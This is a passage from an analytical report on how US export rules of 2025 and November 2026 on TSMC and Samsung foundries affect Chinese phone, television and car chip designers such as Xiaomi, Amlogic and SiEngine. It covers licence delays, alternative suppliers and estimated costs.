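However, Xiaomi shipped few phones with its own chips. Products with those chips had passed a million shipments by August 2026, but sources told Reuters that only about 150,000 were phones, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi Launches Xring O3 Chip Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm*. The rest were tablets and watches. The 2025 rule was therefore never tested with a Xiaomi phone chip made in mass-market numbers.

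### The call to enforce the 2025 rule

Xiaomi's chips might also have got through because nobody was enforcing the foundry rule. The rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its licence requirement, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini had described as covering every country. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In 2026, members of Congress from both parties asked whether the foundry rule was in force.

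Lawmakers from both parties pressed BIS about its foundry restrictions in the summer of 2026. On 8 June the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, urged it to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Nellis, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*). On 17 July Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS that it had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it effective. On 6 August John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to ask BIS to confirm that the rule was still in effect. Alper, reporting for Reuters, saw his letter as a sign that even Republicans were increasingly worried about the administration's leniency.

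BIS had apparently considered settling the matter in June. Warren's letter describes guidance of 17 June that did not address the gap in the foundry rule, although its file name began with "fdd-faqs" (for "foundry due diligence"). BIS later renamed the file without explanation. Warren also cites a Politico headline from the following week saying that the Commerce Department had "nixed" tighter guidance for chipmakers.

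Warren and Moolenaar agreed that BIS should act, but their letters give different impressions of what foundries were doing. When Warren warned that foundries "may once again" supply unvetted intermediaries in third countries, she was describing what the law allowed. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and that many in the industry already read it as binding. He wanted BIS to rule out the other reading before a foundry adopted it.

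Moolenaar's description of what happened in practice is more plausible. In April 2026 BIS extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status, which would have been pointless if foundries were ignoring the rule. TSMC also had a strong reason to be cautious because, by Moolenaar's account, it faced a possible $1 billion penalty over Sophgo. The gap he described concerned designers located outside China, whereas Xiaomi is headquartered in Beijing. Xiaomi's processors therefore very probably passed the 2025 tests, rather than being made when no tests were applied.

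BIS holds records that would help to show how many Chinese phone, television and car chips have needed a licence. Warren asked for the number of licence applications, approvals and refusals for advanced logic chips since May 2025, and for the foundries' quarterly reports. BIS does not appear to have published these records.

Moolenaar suggested that BIS either issue guidance or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate licence requirement for exports by foundries. BIS repealed the rule in November and, according to Morrison Foerster, replaced it with licence requirements for particular countries. Neither Warren nor Moolenaar had asked BIS to close the packaging routes, and Moolenaar mentioned the foundry rule's "various exceptions" without objecting to them. Enforcing the 2025 rule as written would still have allowed Xiaomi's phone processor to ship, so the demand for enforcement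 doesn't explain why the November rule stops it.

### Huawei's loss of TSMC in 2020

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's Kirin phone processors in Taiwan because US law did not yet cover them. In May 2020 BIS extended its direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and TSMC stopped delivering them that September. BIS was targeting the customer, so the rule applied even though most of these chips were for phones. TSMC has not worked with Huawei since the sanctions came into force, according to Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC suspends chip production for Chinese firms*. Chips that TSMC made for Sophgo did reach Huawei, but no one has shown that TSMC knew.

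Huawei could not restore its supply from TSMC by obtaining a certificate or changing packaging companies. On 29 August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last deliveries, it launched the Mate 60 Pro with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, a generation behind the 5 nm chip that TSMC had made for it in 2020. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) cites the phone as evidence that SMIC was violating US export controls.

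### How far these cases apply now

| Restriction | What TSMC had to look at | Chinese phone chips | What restored supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | The customer | Stopped on purpose | SMIC, after almost three years |
| Order of November 2024 | Node and use in AI | Probably spared | Not needed |
| Foundry rule, from January 2025 | Node, packaging company and transistor count | Held until an approved company had packaged them | A change of packaging company, probably within months |
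| November 2026 rule | Node and the designer's location and parent | Held until BIS grants a licence | Unknown |

The 2024 order is a poor guide to what TSMC can do for Xiaomi now. TSMC could argue on behalf of its phone customers then because the restriction depended on what a chip was for and its scope was still being negotiated. The November 2026 rule is already in force, and a chip's purpose doesn't exempt a Chinese designer from the restrictions at the foundry. TSMC can still make the same argument in its comments to BIS, but BIS has since decided not to trust foundries to find out what their customers' chips are for.

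The early 2025 hold remains a good guide for a Taiwanese designer with no Chinese parent, which can still get its chips released by changing packaging companies. A Chinese designer that made that change in 2025 no longer benefits from it. Its earlier delay is a poor guide to how long the next one will last, because it could end the 2025 delay itself but now has to wait for BIS to grant a licence. TSMC's conduct may be more predictable. In 2025 it held chips according to their process node as soon as the rule applied, and released them when it received the packaging company's certificate. It will probably treat a licence the same way.

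Xiaomi's O1 no longer shows that a Chinese phone chip can pass without a licence. It could still help Xiaomi argue for a licence, because TSMC has supplied Xiaomi's phone processors since 2025 and there is no public report of those processors ending up in a data center.

Huawei's experience would become relevant if BIS refused licences for phone chips. Xiaomi would still be better placed than Huawei was, because it could keep buying processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek. But Huawei is the only Chinese phone maker to have replaced TSMC as the manufacturer of a flagship processor, and Xiaomi would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's production lines.

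## Licences, substitute suppliers and forecasts of the damage

BIS's published policy is a presumption that it will refuse the licence TSMC would need for Xiaomi's phone processors. Officials can depart from that presumption, and a person in the industry told the Financial Times that they probably will for phone chips. The harm depends on whether BIS grants licences, how long it takes, and which chips a company can use in the meantime.

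### The policy for a presumed AI chip

If a foundry has to treat a phone chip as a 3A090.a chip, its licence application falls under the review policy for 3A090.a chips, which BIS last rewrote in January 2026. Under that policy, BIS presumes denial for shipments to China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and for shipments anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. The exception is for chips that are shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau and meet a list of conditions. BIS reviews those case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial.

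The more lenient review policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS wrote that exports from abroad stay under the presumption of denial, and *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Morgan Lewis, interprets the rule the same way. The O3 therefore does not qualify, whatever its performance, because TSMC ships it from Taiwan.

The November rule could have changed this, since it amends the same part of the regulations. In the rule's background section, BIS promises case-by-case review for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies, but its summary of the rule includes no such promise for foundries. Nvidia's H200, one of the AI chips that BIS had in mind in January, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. If the detailed amendments don't promise foundries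 case-by-case review either, then, rather strangely, a television processor with a TPP of 40 faces a presumption of denial when it leaves a Taiwanese factory, while an H200 can get case-by-case review on its way to a Chinese data center.

### Could a consumer chip meet the January conditions?

If TSMC flew the O3 to the United States and exported it from there, the chip would easily pass the performance tests but still fail overall.

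| Main condition for case-by-case review | Xiaomi's O3 |
|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 | Passes, at about 1,600 or less |
| Total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Passes, at 113.8 |
| On sale in the United States when the rule appeared in January 2026 | Fails, because Xiaomi launched it in August and sells no phones there |
| Shipments to China and Macau no more than half of US shipments | Fails |
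| No foundry capacity diverted from US customers | Doubtful |
| An independent US laboratory tests the chips in the United States | Possible |

The volume cap alone settles the matter. If *U* is the total computing performance of the chips shipped to US customers and *C* the total for China and Macau, the exporter has to show that

C ≤ 0.5 × U

Xiaomi has no US sales, so *U* and the largest permitted *C* are both zero. Morgan Lewis notes that the policy excludes designs made solely for export, and a chip that a Chinese company designs for its own phones is even further from what BIS intended. The D100 car chip would fail for the same reason, although its estimated TPP of 5,600 is only about a quarter of the limit.

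Other conditions suit data centres but make little sense for phones. The exporter has to describe the physical security of the receiving site and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely, but phone processors end up spread among a large number of individual owners.

The condition about foundry capacity could count against a phone chip for reasons unrelated to AI. The exporter must certify that production for China will not displace similar or more advanced chips for US users, and the O3 uses a 3 nm process that large American chip designers also want. The condition does not formally apply to TSMC's shipments from Taiwan, but officials may well consider it when they review applications for those shipments too.

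The day before the January rule took effect, the White House put a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in roughly the same performance range. According to Morgan Lewis, it exempted chips for consumer products outside data centers. So the US government can treat consumer chips separately from data-center chips, at least where it trusts the importer's account of what a chip is for.

### How long BIS takes

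BIS estimates that filling in the form takes 29.7 minutes, but collecting ownership records and design data for a Chinese customer must take TSMC far longer.

Under a 1995 executive order, the Commerce Department consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy on licence applications, and the government has to decide each one within 90 days or refer it to the president. Time that BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant doesn't count towards the 90 days, so a decision can take much longer.

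Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications were stuck, in what one official called the longest backlog in more than 30 years. The latest average processing time available then was 38 days, for the 2023 fiscal year, when BIS refused 2 percent of nearly 38,000 applications. Those figures cover every kind of product and destination and are too old to describe the queue in November 2026. An application to supply an advanced chip to a Chinese company is also far from typical, so 38 days is better read as an optimistic estimate.

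Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip designed for the Chinese market, is a more relevant example. The government began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and issued the first ones about four months later, in August. Most of that wait was for a political decision rather than paperwork, and BIS seems to have issued the licences within weeks of the administration's decision.

The licence queue may grow this winter. Data centers that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 31 December deadline for approved-designer applications will probably add to the queue. Some of the same specialists will presumably handle all these applications, and those from data centers facing a legal deadline are more urgent than those for television chips.

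Once BIS grants a licence, though, the foundry doesn't have to apply again for every batch, because a US export licence normally lasts four years and covers a stated quantity. The foundry would therefore mostly wait once for each chip design, unless BIS sets a small quantity or a short term.

### The Financial Times's source

In 박's Korean summary of the Financial Times's report, an industry source says the United States is very likely to license consumer smartphone chips, but that the procedure could considerably disrupt production. The Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货*, is weaker, saying that the US government may license the processors and that the wait could delay existing production. Both summaries translate the same remark, so they don't confirm each other, and how confident the source sounds depends partly on the translator.

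The remark deserves more trust on what would happen to assembly lines than on what BIS will do. Somebody in the chip industry will know what happens to a line when the main processor doesn't arrive, but may have no special knowledge of what BIS intends, and neither summary mentions any contact with officials. A foundry or a phone company also has reason to sound hopeful, since it wants to keep its customers and investors calm.

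Still, there are reasons to expect BIS to be more lenient than its written policy. The foundry has to ignore the designer's performance figures, but the officials who read the application don't appear to be under the same instruction, and they can see that the chip is going into a phone. BIS also wrote in November that it wanted oversight of Chinese companies' orders, which it gets from an application whether it grants or refuses the licence. In the same rule, it exempted data centers' work on commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, because this work doesn't pose the same security threat. It could apply that reasoning to phone chips.

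Political pressure, however, makes officials wary of approving licences, since a chip they license could later turn up somewhere that embarrasses them. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the government's first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS released the rule amid predictions of intense congressional oversight.

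Approval for an ordinary phone processor seems more likely than not, mainly because of the kind of chip it is. The unnamed source's remark adds little to that case. Television and cockpit chips have an even stronger case on performance, although the source didn't mention them. The remark doesn't support approval for powerful driver-assistance chips, which may be over the real threshold of 4,800, or for the AI chips of Baidu or ByteDance.

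### Buying a processor from someone else

Qualcomm and MediaTek are the obvious substitute suppliers for a phone maker, because foundries can clear the two companies' chips without involving the Chinese customer. Xiaomi can switch almost immediately by building more of the many phones it already sells with their processors. Switching a phone designed around the O3 is much slower, because a different processor needs a new circuit board, and engineers have to retune the camera and repeat the radio tests and much of the software work. This would normally take nine months to a year, by which time the model is nearly due for replacement.

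Xiaomi designed its own chips partly to avoid this dependence. AsiaOne's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say* (2026) describes the O3 as a bet on a stronger supply chain, and Domain-b's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, deepening push into in-house processors* (2026) names Qualcomm as the supplier Xiaomi wanted to rely on less. But under the rule, bought-in processors currently have a safer supply than Xiaomi's own chips.

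Television makers can turn to MediaTek or Realtek, and six months to a year may be enough to develop a new main board because a television is simpler than a phone. Carmakers would need longer, perhaps one to two years, to move the cockpit software to the new chip and test it through heat, cold and vibration. Replacing the chip in a driver-assistance system is harder still, because the carmaker has trained and tuned its software for one chip and must validate the car's behaviour again on another. Switching to another Chinese designer such as Horizon Robotics wouldn't help, since its advanced chips have also come from TSMC.

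All this helps the companies that buy chips, but not the ones that design them. If a television maker replaces Amlogic's processor with MediaTek's, the viewer may never notice, but Amlogic has lost the order, probably for as long as that model is on sale. A chip designer can therefore lose several years of orders because of a delay of a few months.

### Moving to SMIC

A Chinese designer that used SMIC would not have to wait for US approval, but SMIC cannot offer a process as advanced as those at TSMC and Samsung. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on N+3, an improved version of its 7 nm technology that still fell well short of the two companies' 5 nm processes. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns in one exposure, so it needs several exposures on older machines. This takes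 longer and creates more chances for errors on each wafer.

A rough calculation shows what this would mean for the O3, with its 24 billion transistors on 133 square millimeters. Assume that SMIC's process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a typical figure for 7 nm. The same design would then need

24 billion ÷ 100 million = 240 square millimeters

which is very large for a phone. The bigger die also lowers the yield, the share of dies that work. A simple textbook formula gives the yield as e^(−A × D), where *A* is the die area in square centimeters and *D* the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. With an invented but plausible *D* of 0.5, the yield is 51 percent for a die of 133 square millimeters and 30 percent for one of 240. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. Ignoring the waste at the edges, it would hold about 270 working dies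 of the smaller size but only 90 of the larger. SMIC's real defect rate is probably higher than TSMC's, so the true gap would be wider. Xiaomi would in practice design a smaller and slower chip instead.

SMIC doesn't publish the yield or capacity of its most advanced lines, so it is hard to tell how many chips Xiaomi could get. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that Huawei was its largest 7 nm customer. Huawei needs those lines for AI processors as well as phones. SMIC's actual output in late 2026 may differ from the plan, and even if the expansion succeeds, a new customer could have to wait behind existing ones.

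The prospects are better for television and cockpit chips. SMIC has made 14 nm chips since 2019, and that process is close enough to TSMC's 12 nm process for a television processor. To switch, the designer has to lay out the circuit again under SMIC's rules, find versions of the ready-made blocks for memory and video connections that work on the new process, and pay for a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern. This would realistically take a year to eighteen months, and up to a year longer for a car chip.

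### Older processes and stock

A chip designer can stay with TSMC without a licence by going back to flat transistors at 28 nm. This is nearly useless for AI chips, and the Straits Times points out that the restrictions on memory and packaging weaken those chips further. It is more workable for a basic television, though a chip moved from 12 nm to 28 nm needs roughly two to three times the area and uses more power. The redesign takes about as long as a move to SMIC, so a company that expects a licence within four months has little reason to start either, though it might do so as insurance against the next rule.

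Only existing stock helps immediately. It gives companies more time for every kind of chip, but how much time depends on what each company held before 19 November, and none of the companies named in the press seems to have disclosed that.

The times here are rough, based on how long such work usually takes, and they assume that the supplier has capacity to spare:

| Substitute | Phones | Televisions | Car cockpits | Driver assistance |
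|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor from Qualcomm, MediaTek or another non-Chinese designer | At once for existing models, 9 to 12 months for a redesigned one | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years | 2 years or more |
| The designer moves its chip to SMIC | 12 to 18 months, and slower than a 3 nm chip | 12 to 18 months | About 2 years | About 2 years, in competition with Huawei |
| The designer moves to 28 nm | Unsuitable for smartphones | 12 to 18 months, for simpler sets | Basic displays only | Unsuitable |
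| Existing stock | Until it runs out | Until it runs out | Until it runs out | Until it runs out |

Sputnik, again citing the Financial Times, notes that Chinese technology companies already faced a shortage of components and sharply higher memory prices. A phone maker that can't get enough memory would have built fewer phones anyway, so losing processors reduces its output by less than the number of processors lost. The memory shortage also makes a quick redesign harder, because the redesigned phone needs memory too.

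### A phone launch with a licence wait

Imagine a Chinese company that plans to start selling a phone with its own 3 nm processor on 1 March 2027. Every figure in this example is an assumption:

- The phone factory starts work on 4 January and uses 20,000 processors a week, about a million a year.
- The foundry applies for a licence on 23 November 2026 and ships nothing until it arrives.
- The foundry needs 17 weeks to make and package a chip.

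If BIS takes 90 days, the licence arrives on 21 February. By then the factory should have been running for 48 days, so the company needs about 137,000 processors in stock to keep to its plan. Without stock, the launch slips from 1 March to around 18 April.

That is the milder case, in which the foundry keeps making chips and stores them. TSMC has reportedly halted orders as well. If the foundry finishes the wafers already begun but starts no new ones until 21 February, the first shortage ends on schedule and a second begins a month later. The last of the early wafers reach the phone factory around 22 March, and the next don't arrive until 20 June. This gap is as long as the wait for the licence but comes 17 weeks later. To get through it, the company needs about 257,000 processors in stock at the start.

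| Wait for the licence | Stock needed if the foundry keeps making chips | Stock needed if it starts no new wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | None | 109,000 |
| 90 days | 137,000 | 257,000 |
| 120 days | 223,000 | 343,000 |

If the licence took as long as the 2023 average, a company in the first situation would notice no effect, because the licence would arrive four days before the factory opened. The effect on companies depends about as much on what the foundry does while it waits as on how fast BIS works.

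The assumed million phones a year is far more than Xiaomi has sold with its own chips. It sold only about 150,000 between May 2025 and August 2026, or about 2,300 a week. At that rate, even the harsher version of a 90-day wait would require a stock of only about 30,000 processors, which Xiaomi could easily have. It would need more for its tablets, which use the same chips. The pauses look much more serious for Xiaomi's hoped-for phone sales than for its current ones.

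Most of this damage would also be limited to the transition. A designer knows the final layout of a chip many months before the phone goes on sale, so the foundry could apply for licences for later chips as soon as it receives the file. A 90-day wait would then overlap with the time it takes to make the wafers. The risk of refusal would remain. A 3 nm design costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company would have to spend most of that before learning whether it could receive the chips, which could deter a cautious board more than any delay.

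### What the foundries stand to lose

TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about 122 billion dollars, of which around 9 percent, or 11 billion, came from customers headquartered in China. As an upper limit, a 90-day halt in all shipments to them would delay about 2.7 billion dollars of revenue, just over 2 percent of the annual total. TSMC publishes its revenue by process, device type and customer's home region, but not in combination, so outsiders can't work out how much comes from Chinese phone chips at 16 nm and below.

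Losing Xiaomi's chip orders alone would barely reduce TSMC's revenue. If a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000 and yields 370 good O3 processors, a million processors take about 2,700 wafers and bring TSMC about $54 million, less than 0.05% of its revenue. TSMC might not lose even that, because other customers are waiting for the same production lines. It will obey BIS and perhaps speak up for its customer, but it has no financial reason to fight hard for phone chips.

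Samsung doesn't publish separate revenue for its foundry, and the amount of phone or car business at stake there is unknown. Lee's warning about Korean suppliers seems reasonable for a packaging company that had counted on orders from Chinese chip designers, but it doesn't include a figure.

### Forecasts for the Chinese companies

The early press forecasts are no more precise. 김 and 박 both expect Chinese companies to have trouble getting parts, but neither gives a figure.

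Xiaomi's direct loss from a delayed launch would probably be small. In the example above, a delay of nearly seven weeks would postpone the sale of about 137,000 phones. At an assumed 6,000 yuan each, those sales are worth 820 million yuan, or 0.2 percent of Xiaomi's 2024 revenue of 366 billion yuan. Many of those buyers would wait or choose another Xiaomi phone. A refused licence would cost far more, because Xiaomi could lose much of what it has spent on chip design.

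Amlogic and SiEngine are more exposed, because they have no phones or cars to sell while they wait. How badly they are hurt depends on the share of their sales that comes from 12 nm, 7 nm and 6 nm chips. For SiEngine, which became known for a 7 nm cockpit chip, that could be most of the business. Coverage of the rule barely mentions these companies. AI chip designers are probably worse off still, since they have the weakest case for a licence and 28 nm is no use to them. The Straits Times says the new limits may close one of China's last routes to powerful AI chips.

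Share prices are a poor measure of the damage. The rule that tightened the foundry provisions also restricted rented computing power in data centers, and it came out during the scandal over Huang. A fall in TSMC's shares that week could reflect any of these, and TSMC's investors care far more about demand for AI chips than about a few thousand wafers for Xiaomi. Xiaomi's own shares also move with car sales and memory prices. Amlogic's shares would be more informative because fewer other things affect the company, but even a fall in those would reflect what investors feared in November, before anyone knew how BIS would respond to the first licence applications.
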